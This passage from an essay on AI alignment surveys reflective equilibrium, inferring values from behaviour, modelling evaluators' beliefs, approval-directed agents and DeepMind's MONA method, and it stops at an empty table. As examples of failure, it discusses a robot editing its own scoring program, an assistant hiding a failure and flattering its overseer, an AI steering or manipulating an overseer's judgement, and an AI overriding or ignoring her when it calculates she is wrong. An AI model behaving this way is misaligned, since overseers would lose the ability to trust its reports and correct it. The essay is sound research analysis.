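3. A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying ability to reason must find the simplest set of principles that accounts for the same intuitions.
4. So people's underlying ability always matches the norms, and their errors are lapses in using it, like slips of the tongue.

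In one experiment, people saw four half-covered cards and had to say which hidden halves they needed to see to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. Only 5 of 128 university students answered correctly. In another experiment with the same logical structure, people had to find out whether every sealed envelope had a fivepenny stamp, and 22 of 24 got it right. The second result fits Cohen's view, because it suggests that people have the ability and that the abstract version somehow prevents them from using it.

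Stich's objection starts from Cohen's comparison with language. French speakers and English speakers have different grammars in their heads, so people might also have different underlying abilities to reason. If they do, Cohen's method produces several sets of norms and no way to choose between them. Each set could be right for the people who have it, or the majority's could be right for everyone. But most people seem to ignore regression to the mean and expect the children of two very tall parents to be as tall as their parents, when on average they will be shorter. Stich says that people who reason this way reason badly, even if they are the majority.

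Stich and Nisbett give further examples of bad rules in equilibrium. A gambler who has lost all night on one number may bet on it more stubbornly because he thinks it is due. He would probably endorse the general rule if asked, as the logician Henry Coppée did in an 1874 textbook. In another case, 581 of 664 patients recovered with a treatment and 287 of 328 recovered without it. Both rates are 87.5 per cent, so the figures give no evidence that the treatment works. When psychologists showed people data of this kind, many concluded that the treatment worked, because so many treated patients had recovered.

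A defender of Goodman can reply that the gambler's equilibrium is unstable. If we ask him how past throws of the dice could affect the next one, he will often change his mind. Stich and Nisbett agree, but they found that persuasion also works in the other direction. They made a few people doubt the correct view by arguing that after a long run of heads, a fair coin must produce extra tails to even things out. (They stopped before anyone was fully converted, for moral reasons.)

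This is a problem for any approach in which an AI discusses its proposals with an overseer until her views settle. The AI could help by pointing out that her two convictions about the clinic conflict. But if she could settle on any of several stable sets of views, the AI could also choose arguments that lead her to the set that favours its proposal, and each adjustment might seem reasonable to her. We could then learn little about the proposal from the fact that her approval fits everything else she believes.

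Stich and Nisbett considered counting a rule as justified if it fits the experts' reflective equilibrium. The gambler would then be wrong because statisticians reject his rule. But people sometimes say, without contradicting themselves, that all the experts are mistaken. Stich and Nisbett concluded that to call a rule justified is to say that it fits the considered practice of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate, and that disputes about who is appropriate resemble political disputes. Stich later rejected reflective equilibrium altogether as a test of good reasoning.

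### Human responses as the standard

Dale and Saad use etiquette as an example of a subject where people's attitudes settle the facts. If British attitudes had developed differently, the rules of British etiquette would have been different too, so nobody worries that history has given the British mistaken beliefs about them. Values may be partly like this. If so, human responses would help to determine what is good, as they do in the ideal-adviser theories of Railton and Lewis.

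Street thinks that views of this kind escape her dilemma. One of her examples is a theory on which a person has a reason to do something if, in reflective equilibrium, she would judge that she does. Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium is usually used to justify beliefs, which may still be false. In Street's example, a judgement is true because it would be part of the equilibrium. On this theory, there is no separate truth that evolution could have led us away from, so it is no coincidence that our values are roughly right.

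On this view, if the overseer approves the clinic's closure after ten minutes but would have rejected it after full reflection, her approval was a mistake. But if her approval would survive all the reflection that the theory asks for, nothing further could show that she was wrong. Every other account of good judgement allows that a sincere and well-placed verdict can still be wrong. A skilled nurse with excellent cues will miss some infections, a perfectly consistent gambler can lose his house, and a fair trial can convict an innocent person.

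The immunity is of little practical use, because a real overseer's approval is only a prediction of what she would conclude after full reflection.

The most serious objection is that the answers to some questions do not seem to depend on human responses. Street illustrates realism with the claim that Hitler was morally depraved, which realists take to be true whatever anyone thinks, now or after reflection. If evolution had produced people who admired cruelty even when fully informed, a response-based theory seems to imply that cruelty would have been good. Under such a theory, a powerful AI might also make its plans count as good by changing what people value. A defender could block this by tying the standard to people's current attitudes, but would then have to explain why those attitudes deserve special status and which later changes count as learning.

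Dale and Saad also doubt that response-based views escape debunking completely. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop this belief if they had full information about its evolutionary origin. On a view like Street's, the belief is then false, so evidence about evolution is still evidence against it. Evolution might also explain why people believe that values depend on attitudes. Even if this theory makes alignment easier, that is no reason to think it is true.

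### Fair procedures and social roles

People who can't agree on what would be fair to the villagers may still agree on who should decide and how. In courts and elections, the losing side accepts the result because the procedure was fair, without having to believe the result was right.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to AI. It criticises the "preferentist" approach, in which an AI is aligned if it satisfies the preferences of its user, or the combined preferences of many people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so the preferences change over time and between contexts. Expected utility theory, the standard account of how a rational agent pursues its preferences, also leaves open which preferences are acceptable. They would instead align each system with standards that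 suit its social role, such as that of a general assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate and agree on those standards, which would differ between systems.

Under role-based standards, a pharmacist refuses a forged prescription however badly the customer wants the drug. She can do this without a complete theory of what is good for him. An AI assistant could refuse some requests on similar grounds.

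Roles also limit an overseer's authority. Her approval of the ambulance plan counts if the county gave her the power to decide and she followed the agreed rules, for example by consulting the villagers. Without that power, her approval would not authorise the plan, however wise it was. If she properly rejects a plan that would have saved lives, the AI should still accept her decision.

This makes it easier for people with different values to share the same systems. But someone has to judge which procedures are fair and who has a stake, and those judgements have to be justified too. Dale and Saad suggest that evolution may have favoured some of our beliefs about fairness because they helped people to cooperate. They also imagine a case in which people exclude digital minds from a vote because of a bias that evolved when there were no such minds to cooperate with. The standards of a role can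 also be bad, as when a tyrant's tax collector does his job honestly and efficiently. Requiring everyone affected to agree would rule out many such roles, though people with little power may still agree to bad terms.

Good judgement is also harder when the role is new. Pharmacists have learned what a good pharmacist does through generations of experience, including plenty of mistakes. Nobody has comparable experience with an AI that runs a county's entire health service, so the people negotiating its standards would lack the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for expertise.

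Dale and Saad's own proposal is to give power to a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks and let it act only when a large share of its members agree. An argument that corrupts one member's values would then be unlikely to corrupt enough of the others for the parliament to act on it. As a test, they suggest instructing three copies of GPT-4 to take different philosophical positions, then giving them fabricated evidence of a discreditable evolutionary origin for the belief that early death is bad. The copies would vote on whether to kill a person, who is in fact imaginary, in return for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against would save the person.

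Like copies of Hugh, three copies of one model may share errors that voting can't remove. The design also assumes that doing nothing for a while is safer than doing the wrong thing. Dale and Saad accept that the assumption fails in combat and in motorway driving, and it could fail for the county too. If the members can't agree about the clinic, it stays open, and the people the ambulances would have saved die.

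## Telling people's mistakes from their values

An overseer may reject the ambulance plan because she cares deeply about the village, or because she wrongly believes an ambulance would take an hour to get there. The first reason is a value and the second is a mistake, but both lead to the same verdict. If designers could work out how much of people's approval comes from mistakes, they could remove that part and train on the rest.

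Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual way to infer what people want from what they do. It starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest published use. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh things like traffic, distance, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The method assumes that people choose fairly well by their own standards. If many drivers don't take a fast road, researchers using this method would infer that the drivers dislike it, although they may never have heard of it.

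### Many explanations for the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. The person's policy π is a complete list of what they do in every situation. A pair explains the person if

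p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know π perfectly from the start, so that watching the person for longer can't help.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. They prove it in one line by choosing a planner that produces the policy whatever reward it receives. For example, if a daughter nurses her sick father every day, her behaviour is consistent with wanting only to make him suffer, provided she is bad enough at getting what she wants.

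Suppose Tom takes his pill at breakfast, climbs the stairs at work and orders salad for dinner. Here are three explanations, with a score for each option he had:

| What Tom wants | Pill / no pill | Stairs / lift | Salad / chips | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health (R) | 3 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 | always the highest score |
| Illness (−R) | −3 / 0 | −1 / 0 | −2 / 0 | always the lowest score |
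| Nothing | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | by fixed habit |

All three explanations predict the pill, the stairs and the salad. The first two will agree in every situation Tom ever meets, because the option that scores lowest on −R always scores highest on R. The third agrees because his habits are by definition a list of everything he does. But an AI trying to serve Tom would protect his health under the first explanation and ruin it under the second, and under the third nothing it did would matter to him.

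Inverse reinforcement learning also has milder ambiguities. Some are harmless, such as whether 10 has been added to every score, and observers can resolve some others by watching a rational person in enough different environments. More watching doesn't resolve the ambiguity between mistakes and values. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an AI does in this state of ignorance, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst choice could.

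### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Most people would dismiss the second and third explanations as absurd. Scientists often reject absurd theories by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, and argue as follows:

1. Any pair that explains a person's behaviour can also generate it, by running the planner on the reward. A program for the behaviour therefore needs to be only slightly longer than a program for the simplest pair.
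2. A few more instructions turn a program for the behaviour into the pair with fixed habits and no preferences.
3. So that pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair of all.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward turns any pair into its opposite, which takes only a few more instructions. So the pair in which Tom wants illness is about as simple as the pair in which he wants health.

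The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, in which these small steps take short programs. In a rigged language, the single symbol 0 could stand for the correct explanation of Tom. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't favor the sensible explanation either.

These steps show that the absurd pairs are close to the simplest, but the sensible pair might still be the simplest by a few symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't, because a sensible account of a person has to include a lot of detail about their biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the size of each such effect and why it counts as a bias. People from different cultures disagree about what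 counts as rational, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument.

One objection to the conjecture is that similar reasoning would count against physics. The history of the universe also has an absurd explanation that is nearly as short as the best one, namely a law stating that exactly these events happen. Yet few people conclude that simplicity doesn't help us find laws of nature. One reply is that simple laws may actually produce physical events, while a brain may contain nothing that corresponds to a single reward. In that case, the shortest program for Tom's behaviour might not divide into wants and mistakes.

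The conjecture therefore remains unproved, but the fourth step doesn't depend on it. Even if the sensible pair is the simplest, its opposite is only a few instructions longer, and that small difference is a poor basis for deciding whether to help Tom or harm him.

### Assumptions that would settle it

Tom's friends can easily see that he wants to be healthy, and they would mostly agree about which of his choices are mistakes. Yet the theorem applies to them as much as to a machine. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people didn't get these assumptions from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions, and an AI would need some too.

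Better prediction of people's choices isn't enough to separate their mistakes from their values. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described how we treat something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts this with ascribing preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences. A trusted imitator could predict every choice a person will ever make without indicating which ones the person would be better off not making.

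The theorem covers only behaviour, so looking inside a person might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he is betting as if his were stronger, and she calls. She may want his money and expect to win because the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. For this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites. If we could see how she reached her decision, we could tell whether she estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would need further assumptions to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

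How much an observer can learn about a person's values also depends on what the observer assumes about the person's mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. An observer who assumes only that the viewer's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero can learn which option is best, but has no general way to learn how much better it is than the others.

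A stronger assumption is that the viewer's opinions approach the truth, and that the viewer picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is the option's value to the viewer and β measures how consistently they choose. How often the viewer picks the less valued option is then evidence of how much less they value it. If β is 1, someone who picks thrillers 73 per cent of the time and comedies 27 per cent values a thriller about 1 unit more than a comedy. If β is 2, the same record implies a difference of about half a unit, and β can't be determined from the record.

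Economists face the same difficulty when they study choices under uncertainty. As Rawat and Rust explain, choices alone don't determine both what people want and what they believe, so researchers must make assumptions about one or the other. A model built on a wrong assumption can fit people's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what they want.

Experiments can help once such a restriction is in place. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers users who learn more from good news than from bad. To a passive observer, a biased user looks the same as an unbiased user whose environment has different payoffs, but an observer who changes what the user sees may be able to tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because their policy π already includes what a person would do in response to every possible experiment.

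### Modelling what the evaluator believes

In an early experiment at OpenAI, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people approved because it looked like a successful grasp. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting such approval based on what the evaluator thought had happened. If designers know that she believed the hand was holding the ball, they learn that she likes grasping, and they can reward real grasps.

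In their model, an evaluator cares about certain features of what a system does, and Rᵢ is the weight she gives to feature i. The true value of a piece of behaviour, and her rating of it, are

value = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + …

rating = ε₁R₁ + ε₂R₂ + …

where λᵢ is how strongly feature i is really present and εᵢ is how strongly she believes it is. The designers know every λ and ε. They use the ratings to work out the weights, then use the weights to calculate the true values.

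One of Lang and Forré's examples concerns a security flaw that an evaluator misses in a piece of code. In a smaller version, she rates two programs that both work and both have the same flaw, but notices the flaw only in the second:

| Program | What it has | What she believes it has | Her rating | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | works, flaw | works | 5 | −3 |
| Second | works, flaw | works, flaw | −3 | −3 |

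The first rating shows that she gives working code a weight of 5. The second shows that she gives the flaw a weight of −8, since 5 − 8 = −3. The first program's corrected value is therefore also −3. Without the second program, the designers would know nothing about how she weighs flaws. Her ratings would fit a positive weight just as well, and a system trained with that weight would add flaws deliberately.

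Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if her ratings exactly determine the true value of everything the system might do, so that no change in the weights could alter a true value without also altering a rating. This holds whenever the real features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features she believed she saw in the examples. She can be wrong about many examples, but she must sometimes believe that each possible flaw is present.

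Designers will never know exactly what an evaluator believes, but Lang and Forré prove that a broader model of those beliefs is enough if it meets two requirements. It must be able to represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model can, and it must be complete. These requirements conflict, because a broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity. In their toy example, a hand moves around a small grid and presses a button, and the evaluator sees the scene only from below. Designers can work out her values from her ratings if they assume that she doesn't care which way round the scene is, but not if they allow that she might. They could not have justified that assumption from her ratings.

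In practice, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal workings of a very capable AI model. A second version of the model would stand in for the human evaluator. It might be an earlier, weaker stage of training, or the same model instructed to think like a typical evaluator. Designers would fit the weights to the evaluator's ratings using the second version's features, then apply those weights to the first version's features. Lang and Forré consider the stand-in the shakiest part of the plan. A model can imitate a person's answers, but it is unclear whether its internal features would reflect what that person fails to notice.

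This approach avoids the planner theorem by fixing most of the planner in advance. It assumes that the evaluator may be wrong about what happened but always adds up the features according to her real values. Demski, who holds that no feedback is perfect, would reject this assumption. If hunger lowers her ratings just before lunch, the method will treat that effect as part of her values. Lang and Forré also point out that a trivial model whose only feature is "goodness" always works, but to use it the designers would already have to know what was good.

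### Beliefs about what the system can do

Evaluators can also be wrong about what a system will do next even when they see exactly what it did. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. An evaluator who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car learns to take that road but steers imperfectly, it may go over the edge. The evaluator wanted a quick, safe journey and was mistaken only about the car's ability.

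In their model, people judge an action by how well things would go if the system then behaved as they imagine it will. The best belief for an evaluator to hold is the one whose preferences produce the best system after training. That system may be far from perfect, so it can be a mistake to assume perfect behaviour. If the evaluator misjudges the value of one action by δ, then

result ≥ best achievable result − δ / (1 − γ)

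where γ is the discount factor. With an error of 2 and γ at 0.9, the loss is at most 20, while with γ at 0.99 it could be as much as 200. The proof assumes that evaluators compare single steps and never slip, and that training follows all their preferences exactly.

Dandekar and colleagues extend the bound to several errors by using the largest one as δ. This seems to understate the possible loss when two errors affect the same choice. Suppose one action is worth 10 and the evaluator rates it at 9, while another is worth 8.5 and she rates it at 9.5. She will choose the second and lose 1.5, although each error is only 1.

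They also tested the idea on a grid with a goal and two cliff squares, using simulated evaluators. The system made random moves at a fixed rate, and the evaluators assumed a rate that might be wrong. The table gives the average score after training:

| Rate the evaluators assumed | True rate 0 | True rate 0.1 | True rate 0.3 | True rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
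| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best score in three of the four columns. The exception was the column with a true rate of 0.1, where evaluators who wrongly assumed perfect control did better than those with the correct belief.

A study with real people tested whether such beliefs affect approval. One group first watched a video of a simulated self-driving car behaving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared the same 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if we picked one person at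 random from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash would be more cautious than the other 31 percentage points more often than they would be less cautious.

The evidence is fairly weak. Only 146 of the 259 participants passed the quality checks, and the analysis used only the answers that 46 people from each group gave with extreme confidence. Neither video group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. Still, Dandekar and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups probably started with much the same values. An observer who saw only the groups' choices might conclude that one group cared more about safety.

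Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling evaluators about a system's known limits, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of training. Both measures are meant to correct evaluators' beliefs before they give a verdict, whereas Lang and Forré correct the verdict afterwards.

### What a correction has to assume

The simplest correction needs only two numbers. Suppose an overseer approves a fraction s of good answers and a fraction α of bad ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that if she approves a fraction r of all answers, the fraction that are really good is

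(r − α) / (s − α)

If an evaluator approves 90 per cent of good answers, 30 per cent of bad ones and 60 per cent overall, then half the answers are good. This calculation fails if she approves good and bad answers at the same rate, because her approval then carries no information. It also doesn't identify which of the approved answers are bad.

Estimating s and α requires answers whose quality is already known. *CleanRM* (2026) estimates such error rates from a small amount of feedback that its designers take to be correct. When the answer is a computer program, they can get that feedback by running it. But when the question is whether closing a clinic is fair, someone has to declare certain verdicts correct, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. That assumption may be reasonable, since people agree about many cases, but no further observation of the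 overseer can confirm it.

The error rates must also stay the same during training, which is hard to ensure when a system can learn which bad answers people approve. Suppose the system gets better at this, and the overseer starts approving 60 per cent of bad answers instead of 30. If she still approves 60 per cent of all answers, designers using the old figure will calculate that half the answers are good, when none are.

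Successfully correcting for people's mistakes can give an AI a reason to override them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI which maximises its estimate of an irrational person's reward can gain by taking control of that person's choices, because it would choose better. An AI with an accurate model of an overseer's mistakes would have the same reason to ignore her whenever it calculated that she was wrong, including in cases where its model of her was mistaken. Designers who correct her approval during training may therefore still want the system to obey her uncorrected verdict when it acts.

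## Approving plans instead of rewarding results

A system that obeys its overseer's verdicts can also use them to choose everything it does. In 2014, Christiano proposed a system of this kind and called it an approval-directed agent. It estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano's later essay *Abstract approval-direction* gives the rule as

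choose the action a that maximises V(a)

where V(a) is how good the overseer would consider a to be, on reflection.

A goal-directed agent chooses actions by their results. A goal-directed chess program plays the move most likely to win, while an approval-directed one plays the move that its overseer, Hugh, would think best, even if it has found a better one. The approval-directed program can save Hugh a lot of work, but it won't play a brilliant move that he would reject. Christiano accepted this limit because he thought that approval was easier to define than a goal and that mistakes in defining it would do less damage.

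### Why judge actions

To give an AI the right long-term goal, someone would have to say which futures are good. Christiano thinks people would need to learn more than humanity now knows, and become much wiser, before they could compare futures lasting billions of years. Judging an action is easier, because the overseer needs to know only what the AI knows. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond, and an AI has a minute and a few clues to choose between them. The overseer, Hugh, doesn't need to do the long investigation that would reveal the right box. If he has the same clues and at least as long to think, the AI can choose as well by predicting his answer as by predicting where the diamond is.

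This assumes that Hugh can understand everything the AI knows, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. Christiano calls it a key open question whether Hugh can.

Mistakes in approval also tend to be less harmful than mistakes in a goal. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, his assistant will do careless work, and he can notice and rate more carefully. A system with a mistaken goal has a reason to hide the mistake and stop him from correcting it. If Hugh tells his assistant to shut down, it may calculate that it would serve him better by staying on, but it can still predict that he would approve of its shutting down.

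Christiano's *Act based agents* argues that even a poor model of people would be enough to avoid disaster. A system needs only the vaguest understanding of its users to guess that they wouldn't approve of being killed. A system with a roughly correct model would ask its users what to do and avoid manipulating them, which would let them correct its remaining errors. Yudkowsky disagreed. As Christiano understood the objection, a system might learn that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but apply its own notion of utility and end up killing its users. The same record of approvals could fit both this generalisation and the one Christiano expects, so I don't think anyone can settle the disagreement without knowing how the system learns.

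A conscientious overseer can also lead an AI to take dangerous risks by giving ratings that don't reflect how much is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh, the overseer, knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the AI will drive across. Hugh can prevent this by rating a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.999 and a fatal crossing 0. Driving across still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour now has 0.999, so the AI will take the detour.

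*Act based agents* says that approval-directed agents "only have as much foresight as the user", and Christiano thinks this is in some sense why they are robust. It might be fine if the user needed a few days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds. But if the user could never understand how an action would help them, the AI wouldn't take it.

### Editing the reward and manipulating the judge

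It matters *when* the overseer gives approval. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) explains why by comparing two problems that Demski calls wireheading. In the easy problem, an agent interferes with its own reward. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for every room that its scoring program counts as clean. If the robot predicts its future score and acts to maximise it, its best plan may be to edit the program to report a thousand clean rooms.

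The robot's designers can't rely on punishing attempts to edit the scoring program, because they can't list all the possible attempts in advance, and the robot may keep getting cleverer while the program stays the same. A better solution is to have the present scoring program evaluate each plan. The plan to edit the program cleans no rooms, so the present program scores it zero. Demski calls an agent built this way an observation-utility agent. It has no incentive to edit its scoring program, and its designers don't need a list of forbidden edits.

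The hard problem arises when the score depends on a person. If the robot's task is to make Hugh happy with its work, even the present scoring program may favour a plan that manipulates him into being happy. Approval-directed agents avoid this by applying the same solution again, with the present Hugh as the judge of each plan. Suppose an assistant has made a mess of a project and has two ways to report it:

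| Plan | Rating from Hugh as he is now | Rating Hugh would give afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Admit the failure | 7 | 5 |
| Hide the failure and flatter Hugh | 1 | 9 |

An agent that seeks Hugh's future approval will hide the failure, while an approval-directed agent will admit it, because Hugh would object to the deception if he knew about it in advance. Even a successful deception would affect Hugh too late to change the rating that counts.

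This solution protects Hugh from the effects of carrying out a plan, but not from the effects of hearing about it. Training a system by showing its proposed actions to a person gives the system an incentive to find actions that distort their judgement as soon as the person sees them. Christiano acknowledges this problem in *Abstract approval-direction* and adds that some researchers consider it a fatal flaw.

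One reader of the original proposal imagined a computer that described every possible sequence of actions to a perfect simulation of Hugh, and eventually found one whose description brainwashed him into approving. Christiano answered that this would happen only if the computer searched over whole sequences, and that the harm would come from describing the sequence to someone, not from the agent carrying it out. Rating one small action at a time leaves much less room for brainwashing. But an action that wins approval because of how its description affects Hugh may still be useless to him, even if it is harmless.

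### The human's beliefs or the AI's

When Hugh judges a plan in advance, he relies on his own beliefs about what it will do, and the AI's beliefs may be better. Demski's *Policy Alignment* (2018) argues that the AI should use Hugh's beliefs anyway. (Demski first called the idea "policy approval", but changed the name because it sounded too much like approval-directed agents, which are similar but not the same.) To keep the argument simple, Demski supposes that the human is perfectly rational and that the AI knows their values exactly. The AI should then

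choose the action a that maximises Σ P_H(s | a) U_H(s)

where the sum covers every way s that the world might turn out. U_H(s) is how good Hugh considers s to be, and P_H(s | a) is the probability he would give to s if an AI with this AI's evidence took action a. A value-learning agent, by contrast, uses Hugh's values but its own probabilities.

A commenter objected that if an AI knows the winning lottery numbers, it should buy its user the ticket, even if the user doesn't know that it knows and would rather it didn't. Demski replied that this depends on how far the user trusts the AI's beliefs about lotteries. Suppose a ticket costs £100, the prize is £1,000, and the AI is certain that it has picked the winner:

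| How often Hugh thinks the AI is right when it is certain | Expected gain by Hugh's beliefs | Expected gain by the AI's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 20 | −£50 | £900 |
| 1 time in 2 | £400 | £900 |

A value-learning agent buys the ticket in both cases. A policy-aligned agent buys it only if Hugh thinks such certainty is right more than one time in ten. Demski doesn't want an AI to act in ways that its users have good reason to consider unreliable.

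The commenter would have been content with an AI that had correct beliefs and values, even if it couldn't explain them. Demski wanted people to have a good reason to trust the AI, and correct beliefs alone wouldn't give them one, since they might reasonably think the AI was overconfident. I think Demski's standard is more useful to designers, who have no independent way of knowing that an AI's beliefs are correct, although it means Hugh will sometimes miss out on a winning ticket.

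Demski also describes a case where an AI expects a plan to do great good, people expect it to do great harm, and there is no time to find out who is right. A value-learning agent would carry out the plan, but a policy-aligned agent wouldn't. A critic could say that a value-learning agent would have avoided such situations, since people value having a say in big decisions. Demski accepts that it might, but still thinks the policy-aligned agent does the right thing once the situation arises.

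Policy alignment also avoids part of the problem economists face when they try to infer beliefs and wants from the same choices. Suppose Hugh doesn't insure his house against floods. He may think a flood is very unlikely, or he may not much mind losing the house. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a loss he weighs at 100,000 counts for 100 in his decision, and so does a 1-in-100 chance of a loss he weighs at 10,000. The formula depends only on the product of the probability and the weight, so the AI doesn't need to know which explanation is right. But real people's beliefs are inconsistent, and Demski concedes that the AI would still have to work out which of them are mere mistakes.

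One objection is that human beliefs are often bad. Demski thinks this is only partly a problem, because the formula uses the beliefs Hugh would hold if he had the AI's evidence, so the agent mostly behaves as if it had learned from that evidence. If Hugh trusts a forecasting program more than himself, the agent can also run the program and act on its results.

The commenter's harder objection was that, to do better than Hugh could by himself, the AI might explain its plan until he approved of it, but it would then be aligned with something it could manipulate. I don't see an easy way out of this. If the AI has to use the beliefs Hugh held before the explanation, he will miss out on good plans he doesn't yet understand, but if it can use his beliefs afterwards, it has a reason to be persuasive as well as informative.

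### A person who takes pride in honesty

Byrnes doubts that Christiano's methods for training approval-directed agents would work, but argued in 2026 that people sometimes behave like such agents. In his example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and Alex has come to take pride in being honest too. Hugh's praise would mean a lot to Alex, who could try to earn it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But Alex judges this plan by imagining what Hugh would think of it, and he imagines Hugh being appalled. He therefore rejects the plan, even if he is extremely confident that it would earn Hugh's praise.

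Alex has the imagined Hugh evaluate his plans in the present, as Demski's solution to the hard problem requires. Byrnes attributes Alex's pride to an innate drive for approval. He treats this pride as a case study in how motivation works, and says that any AI design inspired by it might not resemble anything in people.

One commenter suspected that the drive is about cooperation, because Hugh would turn against Alex if he discovered the trick. But Byrnes believes that some people act on their self-image even when they are sure that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it. He claims only that a brain can do this, and even a few such people would be enough to show it. The example doesn't show that pride reliably prevents deception, and plenty of people have lied to someone they admired.

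Byrnes leaves two problems open. The first is that no real person could judge the AIs' plans. A person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, or millions a year, and a useful workforce of AIs would consider far more. Their plans would also be in a form people couldn't read. So an AI would need a learned stand-in for Hugh, which might differ from him. Alex has the same problem, since his pride depends on what he *believes* Hugh values. Another commenter pointed out that if imagined approval drifts away from what is good, nothing corrects it.

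An example in *Stable Pointers to Value II* suggests how a stand-in could go wrong. Suppose people teach a system what a bridge is by labelling examples. The system might learn the concept of a bridge, or it might learn *whatever people labelled as a bridge when they trained this system*. The wrong concept will fit the labels at least as well as the right one, and better if the labellers made any mistakes. More examples don't help, because the wrong concept will fit those too. A stand-in for Hugh might similarly learn what people recorded as approved, including anything he approved while tired or deceived.

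Demski suggests asking people about imaginary worlds that contain bridges but no one to label them, where the two concepts would lead to different answers. But to ask such questions, designers would have to explain the AI's model of the world in terms people could understand, which Demski expects to be very hard.

The other problem is that a stand-in for Hugh has only Hugh's knowledge. An AI inventing a new technology might consider exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up to sound meaningless to any present-day judge. The stand-in's approval or disapproval would be no guide to whether the idea was worth trying.

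Byrnes's own comments suggest a partial answer. A physicist's hero could be Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom evaluated physics theories, and pride in living up to that hero could still affect how the physicist works. An AI's imagined judge might likewise insist on honesty and obedience while leaving technical questions to the AI. But some technical choices are dangerous, and a judge who doesn't understand them can't tell which ones to forbid. Byrnes doesn't know whether either problem has a solution, and says he has no plan for alignment.

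### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A training method from Google DeepMind lets actual people do the judging, or models standing in for them, and it has gone through some experiments. Farquhar and colleagues call it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. They say it has a similar aim to Christiano's proposal, which they turned into something they could test. At each step, training favours the action that maximises

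r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. On the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, explained that the immediate reward mostly evaluates outcomes, so it is often zero for an intermediate step, while the approval mostly evaluates the step's long-term effects.

MONA leaves out the rewards for later steps, as if the discount factor were zero, and uses the overseer's forecast instead. The system can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer in advance. If a first step puzzles the overseer, the system can't learn from later results that the step was useful.

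Suppose a system first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The reward for the tests depends only on whether they are correct, and the reward for the program depends on how many of the tests it passes. With some made-up scores, training on the first step looks like this:

| Tests the system writes | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the program | Ordinary training favours | MONA favours |
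|---|---|---|---|---|
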